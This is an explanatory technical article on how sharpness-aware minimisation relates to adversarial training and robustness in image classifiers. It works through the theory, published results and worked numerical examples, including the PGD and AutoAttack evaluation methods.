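# Sharpness-aware minimisation and adversarial training: how flat minima relate to adversarial robustness

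## What are adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation?

Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) are two methods for training neural networks. Ordinary training tries to minimise a network's error on the training data. These two methods try to minimise the worst error that small changes can cause. Adversarial training makes those changes to the input, for example by slightly altering an image's pixels, while SAM makes them to the network's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Engineers use adversarial training to make models harder to fool, and SAM to make them more accurate on ordinary data.

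The two methods have nearly the same mathematical form, so researchers have asked whether one gives some of the benefit of the other. SAM searches for flat minima, which are settings of the network's weights around which the error stays low. Researchers often ask whether a network that tolerates changes to its weights is also harder to fool.

### Loss, gradient and minimum

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into a score for each possible label. The scores depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the scores are wrong. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label. It is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%.

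The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. It points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the training program moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this many thousands of times. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses a small random batch of the training examples. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. It can also compute the slopes with respect to the input, which an attacker needs.

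A minimum is a setting of the weights where no small change lowers the loss. Large networks have many minima, and two with the same training loss can differ a good deal in generalisation (accuracy on new data). A small change to the weights raises the loss steeply at a sharp minimum but barely raises it at a flat one.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choice. They found such changes for every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. Random noise was much less effective. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random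 noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the network's accuracy was still 51%.

Measuring how well a model resists attack requires a limit on how much the attacker may change the input. This limit is the perturbation budget ε, and it is defined using a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, and the ℓ₂ norm is the straight-line length of the whole change. A common ℓ∞ budget for images is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 on its scale from 0 to 255. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 such values. Moving all of them by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ₂ length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ₂ budget of 0.5. Budgets in different norms therefore can't be compared by their numbers.

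The effect of an attack on a linear classifier can be calculated exactly. A classifier with weights w = (2, −1) labels a point positive when 2x₁ − x₂ is above zero. The point (0.5, 0.75) scores 0.25. If positive is the right label, the margin, which is the score in favour of the right label, is also 0.25. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 does the most damage by lowering x₁, which has a positive weight, and raising x₂, which has a negative one. This moves the point to (0.4, 0.85), which reduces the margin by 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3 to −0.05 and flips the label.

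In general, the best ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, here 3. If the perturbation were instead limited to an ℓ₂ norm of 0.1, the best attack would point directly opposite to w and lower the margin by ε‖w‖₂, about 0.22, which is too little to change the label.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this rule to explain why imperceptible changes do so much harm. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the attack shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the shift is 9.6. They tested a linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s, and the attack raised its error from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

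Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because common designs behave linearly enough for attacks on linear models to work on them. Others had earlier speculated that the cause was the networks' extreme non-linearity. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves each input value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. This is the strongest possible ℓ∞ attack of size ε on a linear model, and it approximates the strongest attack on a deep network with little computation.

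### The two objectives

Adversarial training and SAM both solve what mathematicians call a min-max problem, with an inner search for the worst case and an outer search for weights that keep the worst case mild. Write L(w; x, y) for the loss of a network with weights w on an input x with the right label y. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), minimises the average worst loss over input changes δ:

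$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le \varepsilon} L(w;\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

SAM, which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, minimises the worst loss over weight changes v:

$$\min_{w}\; \max_{\|v\|\le \rho}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(w+v;\, x_i,\, y_i)$$

The weight radius ρ does for the weights what ε does for the input. (Foret and colleagues also add a small penalty on the size of the weights, as most training does.)

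Adversarial training takes the maximum inside the average over images, so each image gets its own worst change. The original SAM formula takes it outside, so all the images share a single change to the weights, the one that most raises their average loss. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, write both maxima inside the average, which makes the two methods look more alike than they do in the original formula. In practice, SAM falls between one weight change per image and one for all images. The standard program finds one per batch, or one per processor when several processors share a batch. Foret and colleagues found that models generalised better when fewer images shared a weight change.

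### How adversarial training finds the worst input

For a deep network no formula gives the worst input, so the program has to search. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this means adding α to each value with a positive slope and subtracting it from each value with a negative one.
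4. Project: set any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

If a pixel has the value 100 and the budget is 8, its perturbed value must stay between 92 and 108. With a random start of 103, a step size of 2 and a slope that stays positive, the pixel moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with this budget and step size, and seven steps per image.

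Once the search ends, the training program holds the altered images fixed, computes the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, and takes an ordinary SGD step. The justification is Danskin's theorem, which shows that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but neither condition holds in neural network training, so the evidence that the method works is experimental. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs reached nearly the same loss, although the maxima they found were far apart. Gradient-based methods therefore probably could not find a much higher loss.

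Adversarial training can fail when the inner search is weaker. When the same group trained with single-step FGSM at a large budget, the network overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

### What AutoAttack adds

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy can be high because the model is strong or because the attack failed, and PGD sometimes fails. Its fixed step size may suit one model and not another. Cross-entropy can also make it fail. If a network's scores are very large, the probability of the right label rounds to 1 and the computed gradient becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a positive constant can restore the gradient without changing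 the network's decisions.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove these failures. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, so a model cannot pass just by having useless gradients.

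Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with reported robust accuracies. It found a lower accuracy than reported for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for eight. One defence had 89% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD but 0% under the full set of attacks. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from 47% to 44%. AutoAttack has since become the usual test of robustness, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes its wide use on public leaderboards such as RobustBench. Robustness figures based on PGD alone deserve more caution, particularly for methods not designed to resist attack.

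### The two gradient computations in a SAM step

SAM's inner search takes only one step, so it is closer to FGSM than to the much longer search in PGD. In each update, SAM computes the gradient g of the batch's loss at the current weights w. It rescales g to length ρ, which gives the weight change v = ρg/‖g‖₂, and computes a second gradient at w + v. It then returns to w and takes the ordinary downhill step, using the second gradient in place of the first. Foret and colleagues found ρ = 0.05 a solid default.

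This method makes two approximations. It chooses the step to w + v by treating the loss as linear near w, and it ignores how v depends on w when computing the second gradient. Foret and colleagues tried including the term for that dependence and, to their surprise, got worse results.

To illustrate the effect of the detour, let the loss be ½(10w₁² + w₂²), which is steep along w₁ and shallow along w₂, and let the weights be (1, 1).

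- The first gradient is (10w₁, w₂) = (10, 1), with a length of about 10.05.
- With ρ = 0.1, the weight change is 0.1 × (10, 1)/10.05, or about (0.0995, 0.00995).
- The second gradient, at (1.0995, 1.00995), is about (10.995, 1.010).

The slope along w₁ has grown by 0.995 and the slope along w₂ by 0.00995, a hundredth as much. The difference is a hundredfold because the weight change is ten times larger along w₁, the steep direction, and the slope there also changes ten times as fast. With a learning rate of 0.05, plain gradient descent would move to (0.500, 0.950) and SAM moves to (0.450, 0.949), so almost all of SAM's extra movement is along the steep direction.

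This valley has only one minimum, so both methods end up close to it. A real network's loss has many minima, and the extra push is meant to move the weights out of steep-sided regions and into flat ones. Researchers disagree about how to measure whether it does.

### What each method was made for

Interest in flat minima predates modern deep learning. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. They argued that weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely than weights at a sharp one, because small rounding errors do little harm. The weights therefore take fewer bits to describe, and by the principle of minimum description length, a network with a shorter description should generalise better. On a small, noisy classification task, ten networks trained with their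 flat-minimum search came within 0.25 percentage points of the lowest possible error, while ten conventionally trained networks were 1.1 to 1.4 points above it.

SAM brought this idea to modern networks. Foret and colleagues started from a bound on generalisation: with high probability, the loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within radius ρ, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. They replaced that term with the ordinary penalty on weight size, so the bound is more a motivation for SAM than a guarantee. The evidence for SAM was experimental. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, SAM cut one standard network's test error from 18.8% to 16.5%. This comparison was fair because the networks without SAM could train for twice as many passes over the data. On ImageNet, a far larger image collection, SAM cut the error of a 152-layer network from 20.3% to 18.4%.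 Neither the bound nor the experiments involved adversarial attacks.

Adversarial training grew out of security concerns. Mądry and colleagues were thinking of self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection. They objected that earlier defences addressed only particular known attacks, and they wanted resistance to a specified class of attacks. They took the min-max form from robust optimisation, a field that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

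### What each method costs

Backward passes take up much of the computing time in training, so counting them is a convenient way to compare methods. Ordinary SGD needs one per step, while SAM needs two, which doubles the computation. Adversarial training with K steps of PGD needs K passes to build the altered images and one more to update the weights, so the seven-step version needs eight. Zhang and colleagues put the ten-step version at about ten times the computation of standard training.

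Some variants of SAM need less computation. In *Adaptively Sampling-Reusing-Mixing Decomposed Gradients to Speed Up Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Deng and Pang (2025) reuse part of the gradient from earlier steps and report a speedup of about 40% over SAM, with comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *EMASAM* (2026) uses a single backward pass. It takes the direction of the weight change from the difference between the current weights and a running average of past weights, so finding that direction requires no gradient.

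Adversarial training usually also lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' wide network reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues measured a fall from 94.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.5% to 58.3% on CIFAR-100, both at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Even a budget of 1/255 lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy to 72.1%. Part of the reason is that the boundary between classes has to clear a whole box around each training image, which requires a more complicated boundary and a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some assigned every image to the same class.

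*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinarily trained models of the same or similar design, to limit the effect of architecture, and finds that the robust models still have substantially lower clean accuracy. Its robust CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 budget have clean accuracies of 82% to 94% and robust accuracies under AutoAttack of 27% to 64%. The exception is CIFAR-10 with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5, where some robust models match the clean accuracy of the ordinary reference model. SAM, by contrast, usually raises clean accuracy, so even a modest amount of robustness from it would be interesting.

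### Two loss landscapes

The loss depends on both the input and the weights, and can be plotted as a surface over either. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which introduced a combined method (AWP) that perturbs both, calls these surfaces the input loss landscape and the weight loss landscape. The input loss landscape shows how the loss changes as one image varies and the weights stay fixed. Each image has its own landscape, and adversarial training flattens these landscapes around the training images. The weight loss landscape shows how the loss over the whole training set changes as the weights vary, and SAM searches for a flat region of it.

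An input budget of 8/255 allows the same change in colour for any network, but the meaning of a weight radius depends on how the network's weights are scaled. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive signals through and block negative ones, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged.

Flatness with respect to a model's weights does not imply flatness with respect to its inputs, or vice versa. For example, a model that multiplies a single weight, w = 100, by a single input, x = 0.01, gives a score of 1. Raising the weight by 0.1 increases the score by only 0.001, while raising the input by 0.1 increases it by 10.

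## Why should resistance to weight changes carry over to input changes?

A neural network begins by multiplying its input by its first-layer weights. Changing either one changes the product, so a change to one can have the same effect as a change to the other. The main arguments that SAM should make a network harder to fool start from this fact.

### One linear layer

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, which gives Wx. An attacker who adds d to the input changes the result by Wd. The following change to the weights has exactly the same effect:

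$$\Delta W = \frac{W d\, x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}$$

Here xᵀ is x written as a row. Since xᵀx equals ‖x‖², multiplying ΔW by x gives Wd(xᵀx)/‖x‖² = Wd. The later layers receive the same signal in both cases, so the network's output is the same.

The size of ΔW is ‖Wd‖/‖x‖, which is at most ‖W‖‖d‖/‖x‖. Here ‖d‖ and ‖x‖ are ℓ₂ lengths, and ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. No smaller weight change could match the effect of d, because ΔW has to turn x into a vector of length ‖Wd‖.

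For example, let W double the first input value and leave the second unchanged, let x be (1, 1), and let the attacker add 0.1 to the first value. The output Wx changes by (0.2, 0). Adding 0.1 to both weights in the top row of W instead changes the output by the same amount. That weight change has size √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.141, which equals 2 × 0.1/√2.

If a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values from 0 to 1 with a root-mean-square of 0.5, then ‖x‖ is 0.5 × √3,072, or about 27.7. An attack that moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has length 1.74, so the matching weight change is at most 1.74/27.7, or 6.3%, of ‖W‖. Many training programs first subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the input's length becomes 55.4 and the attack's becomes 6.95, so the upper bound doubles to 12.5%.

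Conversely, a weight radius ρ covers every input change of length up to ρ‖x‖/‖W‖. With SAM's usual radius of 0.05, ‖x‖ = 27.7 and ‖W‖ = 2, that length is 0.69, which is more than the usual ℓ₂ budget of 0.5 but less than half of the 1.74 that an ℓ∞ attack can reach. A network that kept its loss low on every image, for every weight change of length up to 0.05, would therefore withstand ordinary ℓ₂ attacks on those images. SAM's objective is weaker because it averages the loss over many images.

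Zhang and colleagues use the same comparison to explain why SAM might give robustness. Perturbing the input adds Wδ to the layer's result, while perturbing the weights adds δx, and layers that tolerate one addition may tolerate the other. Zhang and colleagues call the relation between SAM and adversarial training a duality, by which they mean only that SAM perturbs the weights and adversarial training perturbs the inputs. In optimisation, the word usually means that a minimisation problem is paired with a maximisation problem whose optimal value bounds or equals its own. SAM and adversarial training do not form such a pair, and solving one does not give a bound on the other.

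### What each method adds to the loss

For a small change, the loss rises by roughly the gradient multiplied by the change. SAM's weight change has length ρ and points along the gradient, so it raises the loss by about ρ times the gradient's length. The same reasoning applies to adversarial training, with the input gradient in place of the weight gradient:

$$L_{\text{SAM}} \approx L + \rho\,\|\nabla_w L\|_2, \qquad L_{\text{AT}} \approx L + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_*$$

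The star marks the dual norm, a standard term unrelated to the duality above, which measures how much the loss can rise per unit of budget. As with the weights of a linear classifier, it is the ordinary length under an ℓ₂ budget and the sum of the absolute values under an ℓ∞ budget. With an input gradient of (3, −4) and a budget of 0.01, an ℓ₂ attack adds 0.05 to the loss and an ℓ∞ attack adds 0.07.

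Both methods therefore penalise steep slopes in the loss, SAM in the weights and adversarial training in the input. The first-order approximation is rough for a deep network at a budget of 8/255, because the slope can change considerably over that distance, which is why adversarial training usually takes several PGD steps. But it reduces the problem to whether a network with small weight gradients also has small input gradients.

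### Ma and Ying's inequality

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, showed that weight gradients limit input gradients. They studied a network whose output f is a single number. Let W₁ be its first-layer weights, and let g be the gradient of f with respect to the first layer's result, W₁x. The chain rule gives both gradients in terms of g:

$$\nabla_{W_1} f = g\,x^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_x f = W_1^{\top} g$$

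The weight gradient has size ‖g‖‖x‖, and the input gradient has length at most ‖W₁‖‖g‖. Eliminating ‖g‖ gives

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \;\le\; \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1} f\|$$

The factor ‖W₁‖/‖x‖ is the same exchange rate as in the single layer.

A small network with two hidden ReLU units illustrates the inequality. Its first-layer matrix is diag(2, 1), which doubles the first input value and leaves the second unchanged. Its output weights are (1, 1), so the output is the sum of the two hidden activations. The input is (1, 1).

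- The hidden signals are 2 and 1. Both are positive, so the ReLU units pass them on, and the output is 3.
- Each hidden signal affects the output with slope 1, so g = (1, 1).
- The input gradient is (2, 1), with length √5, or 2.24.
- The first-layer weight gradient is a 2 × 2 table of ones, with size 2.
- The bound is (2/√2) × 2, or 2.83.

Flatness enters through the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. Ma and Ying use the trace as their measure. (They call it "flatness", although a larger trace means a sharper minimum.)

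Suppose the loss is half the average squared error over n training examples. Differentiating it twice gives two terms for each example. One comes from the slope of f, and the other is the error multiplied by the curvature of f. If the network fits every training example exactly, the errors are zero and only the slopes remain:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_w f(x_i)\|^2$$

The first-layer weights are some of the network's weights, so their gradient cannot be longer than the full gradient. Squaring the inequality and averaging it over the training set then gives

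$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\;\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

If the small network's target is 3, it fits its one example exactly. The squared gradient is 4 for the first layer and 2² + 1² = 5 for the output weights, so the trace is 9. The bound on the input gradient is now (2/√2) × 3, or 4.24, nearly twice the true value of 2.24.

At an exact fit, the first-order penalties of both methods vanish because each loss gradient contains the error as a factor, so the increase in loss depends on the second-order terms. If every image has its own worst weight change, these changes raise the average loss by about (ρ²/2)Tr(H). Separate ℓ₂ attacks on the images raise it by about ε²/2 times the average squared input gradient. In this idealised setting, Ma and Ying's inequality implies that the attacks raise the loss no more than the weight changes do, as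 long as ε is at most ρ‖x‖/‖W₁‖, where x is the training input with the smallest norm.

This setting assumes an exact fit and the squared loss, so it is narrower than ordinary practice. Small errors change the trace formula only slightly, so the fit need not be exact. The squared loss matters more, because under cross-entropy a network can lower its measured curvature just by making more confident predictions.

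### What the measurements show

Ma and Ying also compared the two gradients in trained networks. They used SGD with various learning rates and batch sizes to train a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a collection of small clothing images, and a convolutional network, VGG-11, on CIFAR-10. In their scatter plots, networks with small weight gradients also had small input gradients. They describe the correlation as strong but give no coefficient. High learning rates and small batches tended to make both gradients small. The plots therefore don't show whether flatter weights made the networks smoother or the training settings caused each separately.

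Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, extended the inequality to networks with several outputs and tested it more thoroughly. They measured sensitivity as the largest possible change in the outputs per unit of input change, averaged over images. They trained 100 networks for each of several combinations of architecture and dataset. Sensitivity rose with sharpness in all their experiments, but not always with the bound. Among four-layer networks trained on FashionMNIST, those with a higher bound tended to have lower sensitivity.

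The cause was the factor in front of the trace, which contains ‖W₁‖ and can vary more between networks than sharpness does. Chen and colleagues also found that, in a network trained on FashionMNIST, replacing the first-layer gradient with the gradient for all the weights loosened the bound most. The same step raised the small network's bound from 2.83 to 4.24.

To reduce both problems, Chen and colleagues added up the output's sensitivity to the signals entering every layer. In the small network, the sensitivity is 1.41 to the hidden signals and 2.24 to the input, for a total of 3.65. The bound on this total is 4.65, about 1.3 times the total, whereas the bound on input sensitivity alone, 4.24, is about 1.9 times the actual value. The total rose with its bound in every experiment. But it measures robustness less directly, because an attacker can change the pixels but not the hidden signals.

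They also examined 181 pretrained vision transformers. After they adjusted sharpness for the size of the weights and sensitivity for the size of the input, flatter models were generally less sensitive, except for clusters of MobileViT and FastViT models. Without the adjustments there was no correlation, so the raw trace is a poor way to compare different architectures.

### Conditions on the first layer

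The inequality is useful only if ‖W₁‖ is moderate. Multiplying the small network's first-layer weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves its output and input gradient unchanged, but raises the bound from the trace from 4.24 to 316. Ma and Ying argue that SGD does not find such lopsided solutions. In a ReLU network, the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers' weights hardly changes during training if the learning rate is small, so one layer cannot grow alone. In their FashionMNIST network, ‖W₁‖ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 steps, and only to 2.27 by step 50,000. Even this growth multiplies the factor in front of the trace by nearly five.

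The derivation also assumes that every entry of W₁ can change independently. This is true of a fully connected layer but not of a convolutional layer, which applies the same few weights at every position in the image. For example, a network might multiply two input pixels by one shared weight, k = 1, and then subtract the second result from the first.

- At x = (1, 1), the gradient with respect to k is zero, because the two pixels' contributions cancel.
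- The gradient with respect to the two output weights is (1, 1).
- The formula gives a bound of 1, but the input gradient is (1, −1), with length 1.41.

The inequality therefore fails. Input changes also cannot be exchanged exactly for weight changes, since lowering one pixel and raising the other alters the output, but no change to k does. Ma and Ying apply the theory to convolutional networks, as do Chen and colleagues. The proof does not carry over to these networks, so the support for the theory there comes from the measured correlations.

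SAM also perturbs the weights in all layers, and its benefits may come from layers other than the first. *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (Müller, Rolnick and colleagues, 2023) limited SAM's weight change to the normalisation parameters, the learned scales and offsets that adjust signals between layers. These typically make up 0.1% of a network's weights, yet perturbing them alone could improve clean accuracy more than perturbing all the weights. A gain in clean accuracy from SAM is therefore not evidence that the first layer has become more stable.

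### Average slopes and worst cases

Ma and Ying's inequality limits the average squared input gradient over the training images, so individual images can still have large gradients, and an attacker can target those images. In a set of 50,000 images, one image could have an input gradient about 224 (√50,000) times the root-mean-square value if all the others had gradients of zero.

A gradient also describes only the immediate surroundings of an image, while an attack moves the image a finite distance. To account for this, Ma and Ying assumed that the weight gradient grows by at most a constant factor within some distance of the trained weights. Because moving the input has the same effect as moving the first-layer weights, this assumption also bounds the input gradient in a region around each training image. They used this bound to prove that, near a training image, the output can change by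 at most a constant times the distance moved.

In the simplest version of the theorem, the constant grows with the square root of the number of training images times the number of weights. With 50,000 images, ten million weights, a learning rate of 0.1, ‖W₁‖ = 2, ‖x‖ = 27.7 and a smoothness factor of 1, it is about 18 million. Versions that assume a stronger kind of stability in SGD can give smaller constants, but the theorem still guarantees little about robustness to real attacks.

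The theorem covers new images only if they lie close to training images. Chen and colleagues measured a VGG-11 network's sharpness on test images and found that it rose as a result of training, as did the network's sensitivity to the input. Sharpness was highest on misclassified images. The two quantities were still linked, but the flatness that training produced on the training images did not carry over to the test images.

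### One weight change for many images

The weight change that matches an attack depends on the image, because x appears in the formula for ΔW. Resisting all attacks would mean resisting a different weight change for each image, but the standard SAM implementation applies only one per batch.

When all the images share one weight change, their gradients can cancel. If raising one weight increases the loss on one image with slope 3 and decreases it on another with slope 3, the average slope is zero and SAM has nothing to correct. Changing the weight separately for each image would raise both losses by 3ρ. One image can also have a high loss when the average is low. If SAM brings the worst average loss in a batch of 128 images down to 0.05, one image's loss can still be 6.4 when the others are near zero. At a cross-entropy loss of 6.4, the network gives the right label a probability of about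 0.2%.

The same difference appears in the curvature. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (2022) notes that, at a minimum, a shared weight change adds (ρ²/2)λ_max to the loss, where λ_max is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. Separate changes for each image add (ρ²/2)Tr(H) at an exact fit. If 128 images have weight gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, λ_max is 1/128 of the trace. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) proves that, when ρ is very small, SAM on the full training set lowers λ_max, while SAM with one image per batch lowers the trace. Ma and Ying's inequality contains the trace, so it gives most support to the one-image version, which is slow on modern hardware and has few users.

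Sharing a weight change across examples matters for clean accuracy as well. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) compares three kinds of weight change on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100: a worst-case change for each batch of 128 images, a worst-case change for the whole training set, and a random change. Only the first clearly improved accuracy. The experiments in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* are consistent with this. With large batches, increasing ρ continued to lower λ_max but no longer raised test accuracy, and sometimes reduced it.

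Some evidence suggests that SAM with separate weight changes acts on the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, which is the quantity in Ma and Ying's inequality. Each image's contribution to an update is the product of this gradient and how wrong the network is on that image. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) applied SAM's weight change to one factor at a time. In deep networks, perturbing only the output gradient worked almost as well as full SAM, while perturbing only the error factor did not. However, these experiments concerned training data with wrong labels, and resistance to attack may behave differently.

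### From flat inputs to flat weights

In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) argue the converse, that a network with low loss around each training input must also have low loss around its weights. They treat the network as linear near the current input and weights. A weight change Δ then alters the outputs by J_θΔ and an input change δ alters them by J_xδ, where J_θ and J_x are the matrices of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the weights and the input. For each weight change, they solve J_xδ = J_θΔ to find an input change with the same effect on the outputs.

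Full robustness around every training image implies some flatness in the weights. A weight change shared by the whole dataset becomes a separate input change for each image, and a robust network already tolerates separate changes. However, the usual, averaged kind of flatness does not imply robustness.

How much flatness follows depends on how strongly the two matrices can stretch or shrink a change. In the worst case, the matching input change is longer than the weight change by a factor equal to the largest stretch of J_θ divided by the smallest stretch of J_x. Yoo and Yoon measured these as 52.56 and 0.20 on CIFAR-100, a ratio of 263. They judged that such values keep the bounds from being loose, but at this ratio, robustness to input changes of length 0.5 guarantees a low loss only for weight changes of length 0.0019, about a twenty-sixth of SAM's usual radius. In the other direction,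 from weights to inputs, a weight radius of 0.05 gives an input radius of 0.017 by their measurements, far below the usual ℓ₂ budget.

The theorem also requires that each matrix can produce every small change in the outputs. Yoo and Yoon justify this with Sard's theorem, but that theorem concerns the output values at which the condition fails, not how many inputs produce them. For example, if all the hidden units of a ReLU network are switched off over a whole region of inputs, the slope there is zero and the condition fails throughout the region. The condition is therefore an assumption, although their measured values suggest that it held in their network.

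Their experiments mostly used data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. Three methods that produce some copies close to the originals, AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix, gave flatter minima than plain training on all three flatness measures, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The flatter CIFAR-10 networks were somewhat harder to fool with PGD at an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5, where the error fell from 77.7% with plain training to between 65.2% and 76.3%. Part of this gain came from better accuracy on unaltered images, where AugMix cut the error by 5.4 percentage points, compared with 7.0 under attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, all these networks had an error above 99%, slightly worse than the 98.5% with plain training.

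Yoo and Yoon also trained networks on adversarial examples from single-step FGSM. If robustness to input changes produced flat minima in practice, these networks should have been flatter than ordinary ones, but they were sharper in five of six comparisons (three measures on each of two datasets). This is a weak test because the training gave the networks little robustness. Under PGD at 8/255, their error rates were still 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98.4% on CIFAR-100.

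The result also does not contradict the theorem, which covers only tiny weight changes. One of the flatness measures adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every weight. In a network of about two million weights, like the one tested, that noise has a total length of about 70, more than 30,000 times the radius of 0.0019.

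## Does sharpness-aware minimisation favour features that survive attack?

Zhang and colleagues also argue that SAM might help by shifting a network towards relying on image patterns that survive a small attack. Three of them made an earlier version of this argument in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023). This explanation differs from Ma and Ying's inequality, which concerns how steeply a network's output changes.

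### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a score for how furry an image looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has changed every input to lower y·f(x) as far as the budget allows. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust.

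The idea goes back to an artificial dataset that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each input has one strong feature, x₁, which equals the label y with probability p and its opposite otherwise, and many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but with 10,000 of them and η = 0.03, the sign of their average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move each feature by up to 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, which reduces that accuracy to 0.1%. The same attack cannot change the sign of x₁, because x₁ is always 1 or −1.

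Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can be highly accurate on this data both with and without an attack. Under a budget of 2η, an attacked input whose x₁ is right looks exactly like an unattacked input from the other class whose x₁ is wrong. A classifier must give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. With p = 0.95, the first kind is 19 times as common as the second. Each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the maximum robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% has at most 19%.

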